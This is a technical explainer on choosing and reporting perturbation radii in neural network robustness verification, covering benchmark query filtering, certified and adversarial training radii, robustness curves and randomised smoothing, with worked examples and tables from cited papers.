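When the inputs are measurements, ε can come from the size of the measurement errors. Suppose the small network reads two sensors whose true values are 1 and 0.5, and the manufacturer gives these limits for each sensor:

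- The reading is within 0.1 of the true value just after calibration.
- Rounding adds an error of up to 0.05.
- The sensor drifts by up to 0.15 a year.

With yearly calibration, the largest possible error is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.3. The errors in the two sensors can occur together, so an L-infinity radius of 0.3 is appropriate. The property holds at that radius, with a smallest margin of 0.4.

The total error has to stay below the critical radius of 0.5, which leaves 0.35 for drift. If the sensors drift by 0.15 a year, they could go about 28 months without calibration before an error could change the class. This estimate applies to one pair of true values, and a full analysis would have to cover all the values that can occur in operation.

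Random noise often has no fixed maximum, so somebody has to decide how rare an error must be before the radius can leave it out. If the noise in each sensor follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a radius of 0.3 covers 99.7% of the readings from one sensor. It covers both sensors at once about 99.5% of the time, if their errors are independent. A proof at 0.3 gives no guarantee for the remaining 0.5%.

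Published benchmarks rarely go through these steps. The engine-life benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 comes from Collins Aerospace, which also wrote ForMuLA, a 2023 report on formal methods, with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company's description of the benchmark, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, cites ForMuLA on why aviation authorities need evidence of robustness. The benchmark's robustness properties allow 2 to 16 inputs to change at a time, by 5% to 40%, but the description doesn't derive either range from the accuracy of any sensor.

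MetaRoom, an indoor-robot benchmark, derives its pixel bounds from camera movement. It uses a detailed 3D scan of a room to compute what the camera would see from every position within a small range, then takes each pixel's lowest and highest values as the bounds in the query. This method is sound because the bounds include every view in that range, but they also allow images that no camera position produces.

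The size of the movement is harder to justify, because a radius of 0.00001 metres is a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the camera on a moving robot would shake. The unit comes from the application, but the number was presumably chosen to be small enough for verifiers to handle.

The power-flow benchmark also uses networks with a real task, which is to predict how to run an electricity grid at a given demand. Its properties bound how far the prediction may violate physical and safety limits when demand changes slightly. The designers adjusted both the size of the change and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample, so neither number measures what a grid operator could tolerate.

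### Radii chosen for difficulty

Queries far from the critical radius are usually easy to settle and reveal little about a verifier, so benchmark designers look for queries that are neither quickly proved nor easily attacked. The table gives four examples from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | How the designers chose the queries |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ε = 1/255 | removed images that an attack broke and images that a quick bounding method proved |
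| CIFAR-100 | removed images that a quick bounding method proved; kept about 18% with known counterexamples |
| Power flow | adjusted the size of the change and the limit on violations against a simple attack |
| Certified training | sorted images by how long α,β-CROWN took, then drew some from each group |

The filter for the vision transformers removed images on which a 100-step attack succeeded from any of 1,000 random starting points, so the images that remain are either robust or unusually hard to attack.

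In the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN tried to verify 10,000 images on each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The designer then chose ten images per network: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer but finished, and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 4.99% of the original 60,000 queries.

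Papers on new verifiers use similar methods. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) chose a radius for each image with a binary search between 0 and 16/255. If a basic branch-and-bound verifier settled the query without splitting it, the search moved to a larger radius after a proof and a smaller one after a counterexample. It stopped at the first radius where the verifier had to split. On the small network, with plain intervals and a range from 0 to 0.6, this search would stop at its first radius, 0.3, because intervals can't decide it.

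Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, studied networks whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. For each image, they searched for the largest L1 radius that a method could prove within an hour, starting from a radius of 1 and running six search steps. A timeout counted as a failure, so the search then tried a smaller radius.

The radii from this search depend heavily on the verification method. On the largest network, the average radius over the same ten images was 0.64 with the oldest of the five methods and 3.88 with the newest. Running times were also harder to compare, because the methods had searched different radii. For the largest network, the four fastest methods had only 25 of the 60 possible queries in common.

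### Solve rates on filtered queries

A verifier's solve rate is the share of queries it settles, either by proof or by counterexample. Suppose a designer filters 1,000 images for each of two networks, and a verifier then spends longer on the 100 that remain. The solve rate on a filtered set like this is almost no guide to how robust the network is.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because a quick method proved them | 600 | 200 |
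| Removed because an attack broke them | 300 | 700 |
| Left in the benchmark | 100 | 100 |
| Proved in the benchmark | 60 | 60 |
| Violated in the benchmark | 10 | 10 |
| Unsolved | 30 | 30 |
| Solve rate | 70% | 70% |
| Certified accuracy on all 1,000 | 66% | 26% |

The two networks have identical benchmark results, although the first has a much higher certified accuracy. The share of proofs in the benchmark, 60%, is lower than the first network's certified accuracy and far higher than the second's.

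A solve rate can depend heavily on the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran 173 queries on one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. With the same network and radii, the basic verifier settled 42 queries (24%), α,β-CROWN settled 58 (34%), and one version of their own tool, Oliva, settled 159 (92%). The queries came from only 53 images, so some images counted several times.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, separates robustness from verifier performance even more clearly. It takes an existing query and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The rewritten network has exactly the same robust accuracy as the original, so if a verifier solves fewer of the rewritten queries, the network's robustness can't be the cause.

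### The case for hard queries

Filtering makes sense when the aim is to compare verifiers. A VNN-COMP benchmark normally has a total running time of six hours, and queries that every tool settles in a second take up places without showing how the tools differ. Random sampling would often miss the hard cases. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, only 1.34% of images timed out, so a random sample of ten would contain no timeouts about 87% of the time.

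Known counterexamples also help protect the scoring against faulty tools. About 36 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries have counterexamples. A tool that answered "holds" every time could earn at most 1,640 points on the other queries, but it would lose 5,400 if competitors found those counterexamples. The vision transformer benchmark largely lacks this protection.

A filter can also favour some tools over others. The 18 timeouts in the certified-training benchmark are queries that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds with its standard settings. The competition allowed an average of 360 seconds, so without better settings or faster hardware the tool would solve at most 42 of the 60 queries. A verifier with different strengths could still solve some of the other 18. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues kept only queries on which the basic verifier had to split. Oliva was up to 80 times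 faster than existing tools on the CIFAR-10 queries, but the gain over a whole test set would be smaller if many images need no splitting.

Designers can avoid most of the confusion by reporting how many images each filter removed. With the counts for the two networks above, a reader can add the 600 or 200 quick proofs to the 60 from the benchmark to recover the certified accuracy. The certified-training benchmark has 60 hard queries for ranking verifiers, and its description gives each network's certified accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

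## Training at one radius and checking at another

Training a network to resist small input changes also requires an epsilon. This training radius limits how far inputs may move during training, while the checking radius is the epsilon in the property verified afterwards. The two are often equal but can differ. Of the two, a verifier needs only the checking radius, but its verdict also depends on the training radius, which affects the network's weights.

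### Where epsilon enters training

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The small network has a margin of 1 at (1, 0.5), so its loss there is 0.31 if A is the correct class.

Robust training tries to reduce the highest loss within ε of each training input. Finding that loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods estimate it. Adversarial training runs an attack within ε and uses the loss at the input it finds, which may be too low because the attack can miss the worst input. Certified training computes a lower bound on the margin for all inputs within ε and uses the loss at that bound, which may be too high. The bound usually comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*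 (2026) describes as the core of all the leading recent methods.

The table compares the small network with a variant whose hidden values are ReLU(2·x2) and ReLU(−2·x2). The variant has the same margin at (1, 0.5) and the same critical radius, 0.5, but it does not use x1, so intervals give its exact margin.

| | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss, ε = 0.4 | Certified loss, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
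| Small network | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Variant without x1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both networks have the same adversarial loss at this input, so adversarial training on it wouldn't favour either. Certified training would favour the variant, which is no more robust but much easier to prove robust.

The same difference appears in real networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255. The adversarially trained one withstood a standard set of attacks at that radius on 41.6% of test images, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved none of the first 500 robust. The other network, trained with a mix of attacks and interval bounds, withstood the attacks on 36.8% of test images, and the verifier proved 35.8% of the first 500 robust.

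Mixed methods like this one now give the best results. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and certified losses. SABR runs an attack, then computes intervals over a smaller box around the input the attack finds. The attack can also have its own radius, so a single network may have two training radii.

### Raising epsilon gradually

On an untrained network, interval bounds can become extremely loose after a few layers, which makes training unstable. Certified training therefore usually starts with ε at 0 and raises it over many epochs (passes through the training data). According to Kaulen and colleagues, early methods raised ε linearly, while newer ones raise it exponentially for the first quarter of those epochs and linearly after that, which keeps ε small for longer.

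*BernBRS* (2026) adapts ε during training, starting at a tenth of the target radius. After each epoch, it multiplies ε by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80% and by 0.8 otherwise. Reaching the target takes at least 11 increases, and if certified accuracy stays below 80%, ε never reaches it. The target listed in a paper's settings can therefore be larger than any radius used in training. The rule measures certified accuracy on test images, so the test set influences the training.

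### A grid from 2020

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) checked networks at radii other than the one used in training. Binarised networks restrict weights and hidden values to a few whole numbers, which lets a logic solver verify them quickly. At the time, exact verification of comparable ordinary networks took about 5 to 420 seconds per image, so testing a full grid of training and checking radii would have been very slow.

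They used adversarial training and raised ε linearly from 0 over the first 100 of 200 epochs. These are the results for the larger of their two MNIST designs. "Attack" is the share of test images that stayed correctly classified under attack, "proved" is the share the verifier proved robust, and "time" is the solver's average time per image in milliseconds.

| Checking radius | Trained at 0.1: attack | Proved | Time | Trained at 0.3: attack | Proved | Time |
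|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 91.7% | 2.5 | 94.8% | 93.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 12.9 | 92.2% | 88.6% | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 87.0% | 40.1% | 126.9 | 87.9% | 77.6% | 3.9 |

Accuracy on unchanged images was 97.5% for the network trained at 0.1 and 96.4% for the one trained at 0.3. The CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 47.4% and 35.0%:

| Checking radius | Trained at 2/255: attack | Proved | Time | Trained at 8/255: attack | Proved | Time |
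|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.2% | 30.5% | 9.7 | 32.5% | 31.2% | 8.7 |
| 5/255 | 28.2% | 13.3% | 13.6 | 29.2% | 26.4% | 8.4 |
| 8/255 | 19.6% | 5.0% | 14.1 | 26.4% | 22.6% | 9.0 |

The verifier was complete and almost never timed out, so "proved" is very close to true robust accuracy. The gap between the two percentages therefore comes from images on which the attack missed a counterexample. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, the network trained at 0.1 scores highest under the attack, but the network trained at 0.3 has the highest proved percentage.

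The absolute percentages don't carry over to ordinary networks, because Jia and Rinard rounded MNIST pixels to multiples of 0.61, so a black pixel brightened by 0.3 still counts as black. Both networks use the same rounding, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but each result comes from a single training run.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A larger training radius usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Results from current certified training methods show how large the drop can be. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods under the same conditions, and Kaulen and colleagues later tuned several of them more thoroughly. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first two result columns are for MTL-IBP, and the last is for De Palma's CC-Dist.

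| Images and checking radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues | De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2 / 98.4 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.7 / 93.9 | 98.7 / 93.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 81.6 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 55.2 / 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 | 43.9 / 27.6 |

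The networks in each row were trained for that row's checking radius. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST lowers it by less than one.

Much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from making networks provably robust. The adversarially trained networks in Mao and colleagues' benchmark kept a clean accuracy of 88.7% at 2/255 and 78.7% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of these networks as roughly zero, based on only ten images per network. De Palma's verifier proved robustness for 17.4% of 500 images on an adversarially trained TinyImageNet network, so the certified accuracy of adversarially trained networks is not always close to zero.

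Adversarial training at larger radii can reduce accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 87.9% to 79.9%, 72.2% and 67.7% as the training radius rises from 4/255 to 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports slightly lower accuracy at 8/255 than at 4/255 on every medical dataset tested, and attributes this to larger changes leaving the network fewer features it can rely on.

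High clean accuracy at a large training radius can be a warning sign. In *SORA*'s comparison of methods, MultiGrad has a clean accuracy of 74.9% at 16/255, slightly above its 73.5% at 12/255, but its accuracy under attack is 0%. Fast adversarial training uses attacks that need little compute, and a network can learn to resist those without resisting stronger ones. A stated training radius is therefore no evidence of robustness at that radius.

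### Easier proofs at smaller radii

Training at a larger radius can make a network easier to verify at a smaller one. In Jia and Rinard's MNIST results at a checking radius of 0.1, the solver took 1.0 milliseconds per image for the network trained at 0.3 and 2.5 milliseconds for the one trained at 0.1. At a checking radius of 0.3, the difference was more than thirtyfold. The saving at 0.1 hardly matters in practice, because building each query took about 100 milliseconds.

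For ordinary networks, the benefit comes partly from tighter interval bounds. Mao and colleagues measure tightness by approximating the network locally as linear, then dividing the exact half-width of an output's range by the half-width from intervals. For the margin of the small network, tightness is 2ε/4ε, or 0.5, and for the variant without x1 it is 1. Networks trained for larger radii had much higher tightness, so interval bounds overestimate their output ranges less.

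Some methods deliberately train at one radius and check at another. Kaulen and colleagues let the training radius vary from one to two times the checking radius. With plain IBP training, larger multiples gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

The benefit of training at a larger radius has limits. In Mao and colleagues' estimates, it didn't always reduce the number of ReLUs that switch between on and off within the ball, which are the ones a branch-and-bound verifier may have to split. The loss of clean accuracy can also cancel out most of the gain. In Jia and Rinard's CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 raised the share of correctly classified images that were robust from 64% to 89%. But certified accuracy rose by less than one point because the network classified far fewer images correctly.

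### Beyond the training radius

Robust accuracy can't rise as the checking radius grows, but how fast it falls can vary. The training loss covers only inputs within the training radius, so it doesn't penalise a network whose predictions change just outside it. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), which trains game-playing agents, claims a guarantee only at the training radius and leaves larger radii as an open problem.

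*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a clear example of a rapid fall in accuracy. The networks classify Fashion-MNIST images, and the last two columns give accuracy under a 20-step attack with three random starts.

| Training | Clean | Attack at 0.1 | Attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

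The fall to 8.4% is real, but the 68.2% may be too high because the attack can miss counterexamples. In Jia and Rinard's MNIST results, the network trained at 0.1 seems to degrade slowly under attack, from 95.5% to 87.0%, while the verifier shows a fall from 91.7% to 40.1%. Using only an attack to measure robustness beyond the training radius can therefore hide most of the decline.

### Comparing training methods

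A comparison at one checking radius favours networks trained for that radius. Suppose Durgule's network is trained at 0.1 in one paper, the same design is trained by the same method at 0.2 in another, and the two are compared at 0.2 in a third. The network trained at 0.2 leads by 60 points. At a checking radius of 0.1 it leads by only about 2 points, and on unchanged images it is behind.

Requiring the same training radius for every method doesn't fully solve this, because some methods work best with a training radius larger than the checking radius. It is fairer to give each method the same budget for tuning its training radius and other settings.

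Tuning also involves a choice between clean and certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network from the same method improves one accuracy without lowering the other. For CROWN-IBP, an older method, Mao and colleagues report 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found a setting that reaches 76.3% and 60.9%, so the earlier comparison understated the method on both measures.

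At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed. Plain IBP, introduced in 2018, reaches 35.4% with good tuning, compared with 35.1% for CC-Dist in 2026. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy, at 55.2% compared with 51.0% for IBP.

The main experiments behind these fronts tuned settings on the test images, as is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the fronts at 2/255 were worse for every method. Each front also covers only one checking radius, so a network on the front at 2/255 may do badly at 8/255.

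A fair comparison would therefore require stating every training radius and schedule, tuning on separate validation images, and reporting clean and certified accuracy at several checking radii with the same verifier and time limit. This takes a lot of computing time. Verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but a limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the front almost unchanged. Checking the largest radius first saves more time, because a proof at that radius also holds at smaller ones.

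## Reading results across a range of radii

A robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.2 is one point on a curve of robust accuracy against ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs whose critical radius exceeds ε, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy and steps down each time ε reaches another input's critical radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed using these curves instead of "point-wise" measures, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes them as the main tool that should drive robustness evaluations.

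Suppose the small network's test set has five inputs, all with correct class A. The table gives each input's L-infinity critical radius and the results of plain interval bounds and of a weak attack that changes only x2.

| Input | Critical radius | Intervals prove robustness below | Weak attack succeeds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
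| (−1, 1.6) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (1, −0.2) | misclassified | – | – |

Robust accuracy is 80% for ε below 0.2, 60% from 0.2, 40% from 0.3, 20% from 0.5 and 0% from 1. Measuring it only at ε = 0.15 and 0.4 would give 80% and 40%. Because robust accuracy is monotonic in ε, it must stay between 80% and 40% between these radii, but linear interpolation is a guess. At 0.19, interpolation gives about 74% when the true value is 80%, and at 0.35 it gives 48% when the true value is 40%.

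### The band around the curve

For large networks, researchers rarely know every critical radius, so they bound the curve from both sides. Certified accuracy is the lower bound, because every input with a valid proof is robust. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly when attacked, is the upper bound, because an input with a valid counterexample can't be robust.

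| ε | Misclassified | Proved | Violated | Unresolved | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The width of the band is the share of unresolved inputs. The true value can be anywhere in the band, including at either edge, so the midpoint is no better an estimate than any other point.

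Many papers report only an upper bound on robust accuracy and call it robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that even AutoAttack, the group of attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard, gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much this bound can change. The table gives the median share of predictions that survived 10-step and 100-step versions of the same attack.

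| L-infinity radius | 10 steps | 100 steps | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 66.7% | 56.1% | 10.6 |
| 0.375/255 | 48.7% | 33.9% | 14.8 |
| 0.5/255 | 33.4% | 17.8% | 15.6 |
| 0.75/255 | 15.1% | 4.7% | 10.5 |
| 1/255 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 4.8 |

The 10-step attack and the longer one differ most in the middle of the range of radii. At 1/255 both succeed on almost every input, so comparing them only at that radius would make the 10-step attack look nearly as good as the longer one.

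### Counting misclassified inputs and timeouts

If the property requires the correct label, a misclassified input is not robust at any radius. It should stay in the total and count as a failure everywhere on the curve, as it does in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Leaving out misclassified inputs makes every curve start at 100%, even for a very inaccurate network.

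Counting misclassified images as having a radius of zero can remove a network's lead in mean critical radius. Bosman and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with two kinds of adversarial training and searched for critical radii on 100 test images. The mean radius was 0.290 for the network trained with the stronger attack and 0.223 for the other. These means exclude misclassified images, of which the first network had 23 and the second had none. Counting those 23 images as zero lowers the first mean to 0.290 × 0.77 = 0.223, the same as the second.

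Timeouts belong in the total too. Suppose a study checks 100 images at one radius, with these results:

- 10 misclassified
- 50 proved robust
- 25 violated
- 15 timed out

Certified accuracy is 50%. If every timeout were robust, robust accuracy would be 65%, so the true value is between 50% and 65%. A study that drops the timeouts would report 50 out of 85, or 59%. If it also dropped the misclassified images, it would report 50 out of 75, or 67%, which is above the 65% maximum.

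The same rule applies when a search has found a radius for each input. The largest proved radii give the lower edge of the band, and the smallest radii with a counterexample give the upper edge.

### Curves that cross

Suppose two networks, A and B, have these critical radii on the same five inputs:

- A: 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.10, 0.10
- B: 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04

| ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
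|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 0% | 0% |

B is more robust at a radius of 0.03 and A is more robust at 0.05, so whether A is more robust than B depends on the radius.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found the same pattern in published CIFAR-10 networks. The paper reports error rates under attack, which are converted to accuracy in the table.

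| ε | Adversarial training | Robust loss (KW) | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. These rankings compare upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could change them, especially the last place at 8/255, which depends on a one-point difference. The network's change from 5 points ahead of the robust-loss network to 19 points behind it is much harder to attribute to the attack.

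Bosman and colleagues compared two networks, mnist-net and relu_4_1024, and found that which one was more robust depended on ε. They used a complete verifier, so a weak attack cannot be the cause. Among the training images each network classified correctly, mnist-net was robust on 100% at ε = 0.012 and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for mnist-net and 66% for relu_4_1024.

In theory, the order of two classifiers by robustness can change any number of times as the radius grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that they surveyed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one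 radius.

Whether two curves cross can also depend on the norm, as it does for the inputs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5) with one classifier that checks whether x2 is positive and another that checks whether x1 + x2 is positive.

| Classifier | L-infinity critical radii | L2 critical radii |
|---|---|---|
| x2 > 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 > 0 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.42, 0.57 |

In L-infinity, the first classifier is at least as robust as the second at every radius. In L2, the second is more robust at radii between 0.5 and 0.57. Switching from L-infinity to L2 stretches a linear classifier's curve by a constant factor, which is 1 for the first classifier and about 1.41 for the second.

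A curve can also show overfitting to the training radius. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained at a radius of 0.1, Risse and colleagues found that the curve's slope changed at about 0.1, where the training loss stops penalising errors.

### What the critical radii look like

A robustness curve contains the same information as the distribution of critical radii. Bosman and colleagues studied this distribution for the 12 MNIST classifiers in their k-binary search experiments, using about 100 training and 100 test images for each. For 11 of the 12, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most radii are moderate, with a long tail of large ones.

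If the log-normal shape held generally, two numbers would describe the whole curve, and researchers could estimate it from a small sample. The evidence is weaker than "11 of 12" suggests. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. With 100 images, the gap must reach about 14 percentage points before the test rejects a given curve at the usual 5% level. When they ran five of the networks on 400 other images, the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples and for radii on a fixed grid, but the log-normal curve may also be only a rough approximation.

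The log-normal distribution fits worst at the smallest radii, which matter most for robustness. For the network net_256x6, the mean radius on training images was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation gives less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a radius below 0.003, yet the smallest recorded radius among 97 images was 0.001. The recorded radii are lower bounds, so a timeout could explain this value. Even so, checking the least robust inputs directly is more reliable than estimating their radii from a fitted curve.

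The researchers also compared training images with test images and found no significant difference for any of the 12 networks. However, with only about 100 images on each side, a gap of up to 19 points could go undetected. A later experiment on three networks used 1,000 images on each side, which reduced that limit to about 6 points, and found a significant difference for one of them, mnist-net.

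An image that is fragile for one network is often fragile for another. The average rank correlation between two networks' critical radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that the images have the same order for both networks. Networks with similar designs tended to have higher correlations, up to 0.82 on training images. The two networks whose curves cross, mnist-net and relu_4_1024, had the lowest correlations, at 0.18 and 0.13.

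Adversarial training greatly increased the radii on MNIST. For relu_4_1024, the mean radius on correctly classified test images rose from 0.073 to 0.223 or 0.290, depending on the attack used in training. The radii of most adversarially trained MNIST networks no longer fitted a log-normal distribution. On traffic signs, one network's radii fitted a log-normal distribution only after adversarial training.

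On larger datasets, timeouts and memory errors made the bands too wide for firm conclusions. For one traffic-sign classifier, adversarial training raised the mean proved radius from 0.007 to 0.015. But the band between the largest proved radius and the smallest violated one averaged 0.010 before adversarial training and 0.029 after it. The ordinary network's true mean could therefore be as high as 0.017, above the 0.015 proved for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the verifier answered no queries for 62% of the test images on one adversarially trained network.

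### Small samples and individual classes

A robustness proof for one input doesn't establish robustness for inputs outside the test set. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a key limitation of provable methods. At 95% confidence, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 randomly chosen images and about 3 points with 1,000. If all 100 images are robust, the same confidence level still allows a failure rate of up to about 3% on other images.

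The crossing between mnist-net and relu_4_1024 shows how much the numbers can change. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues checked the same two networks on 1,000 images per dataset, 100 for each digit.

| | mnist-net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.012, about 100 images | 100% | 93% |
| ε = 0.012, 1,000 images | 94.8% | 93.9% |
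| ε = 0.04, about 100 images | 49% | 66% |
| ε = 0.04, 1,000 images | 40.4% | 71.9% |

The curves still cross, but mnist-net's lead at 0.012 shrinks from 7 points to 1, and its deficit at 0.04 grows from 17 points to more than 31. According to the larger study, misclassified images should count in robust accuracy, but its figures seem to leave them out. Relu_4_1024 classified only 929 of the training images and 935 of the test images correctly, so its 93.9% at 0.012 can't be a share of all 1,000 images. That share would be about 87% or 88%.

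In the same experiments, critical radii differed significantly between digits, even within one network. One network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit. For images of a 9, the radius needed to cause a misclassification also often differed significantly depending on which wrong digit the network output.

An overall curve averages over these differences. If some errors are more serious than others, a user needs a separate curve for each important class, which takes more data. A balanced sample of 100 images has only 10 of each digit, so the margin of error for one digit can be about 30 percentage points.

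### Mean radius and area under the curve

Several summaries reduce a curve to one number. The mean critical radius equals the area under the curve if misclassified inputs count as zero. Each of n inputs adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from 0 to its critical radius, and the strips add up to the mean. For networks A and B, the usual summaries disagree:

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean radius, or full area | 0.052 | 0.04 |
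| Median radius | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Smallest radius | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Area up to ε = 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.04 |

A's higher mean comes entirely from two very robust inputs. Raising their radii from 0.10 to 0.20 would increase the mean to 0.092 without changing the radii of the other three. That increase would be misleading if changes larger than 0.10 never occur in the application or would alter the correct label.

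Measuring the area only up to a maximum radius avoids rewarding robustness that nobody needs, but the result then depends on that maximum. B has the larger area if the maximum is between 0.02 and 0.07, and A has the larger area if it is above 0.07. The area also gives equal weight to every radius up to the maximum, although small changes may be far more common than large ones.

The median doesn't show how fragile the worst inputs are, and the smallest radius depends on a single input. Each summary can be useful for a particular question, but none can replace the curve when the curves of two networks cross.

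### Randomised smoothing and average certified radius

Mean radius has been especially influential in research on randomised smoothing, which can certify networks too large for most verifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not the original network.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability p_A under this noise, and p_A is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier keeps that class within an L2 radius of

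R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so p_A = 0.9 gives R = 0.64 when σ is 0.5.

The noise level σ is a second parameter, and it changes the classifier itself. For the small network at (1, 0.5), noise with σ = 0.25 leaves the input in class A about 97.7% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. With σ = 1, the input stays in class A about 66% of the time, and the radius falls to 0.41. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that, for real networks, the average certified radius often rises with σ and then falls.

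The method cannot compute p_A exactly for a large network, so it estimates p_A from N noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit. Typical settings are N = 100,000 and an error probability α of 0.001 per input. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, these settings can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. The certified accuracy curve for σ = 0.25 therefore drops to zero by a radius of about 0.95, even if the smoothed classifier is robust at larger radii.

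Two papers could also report different curves for the same classifier and noise level if they use different formulas for the certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the formula above with one that uses the probabilities of the two most common classes, which can certify a positive radius even when p_A is below 0.5.

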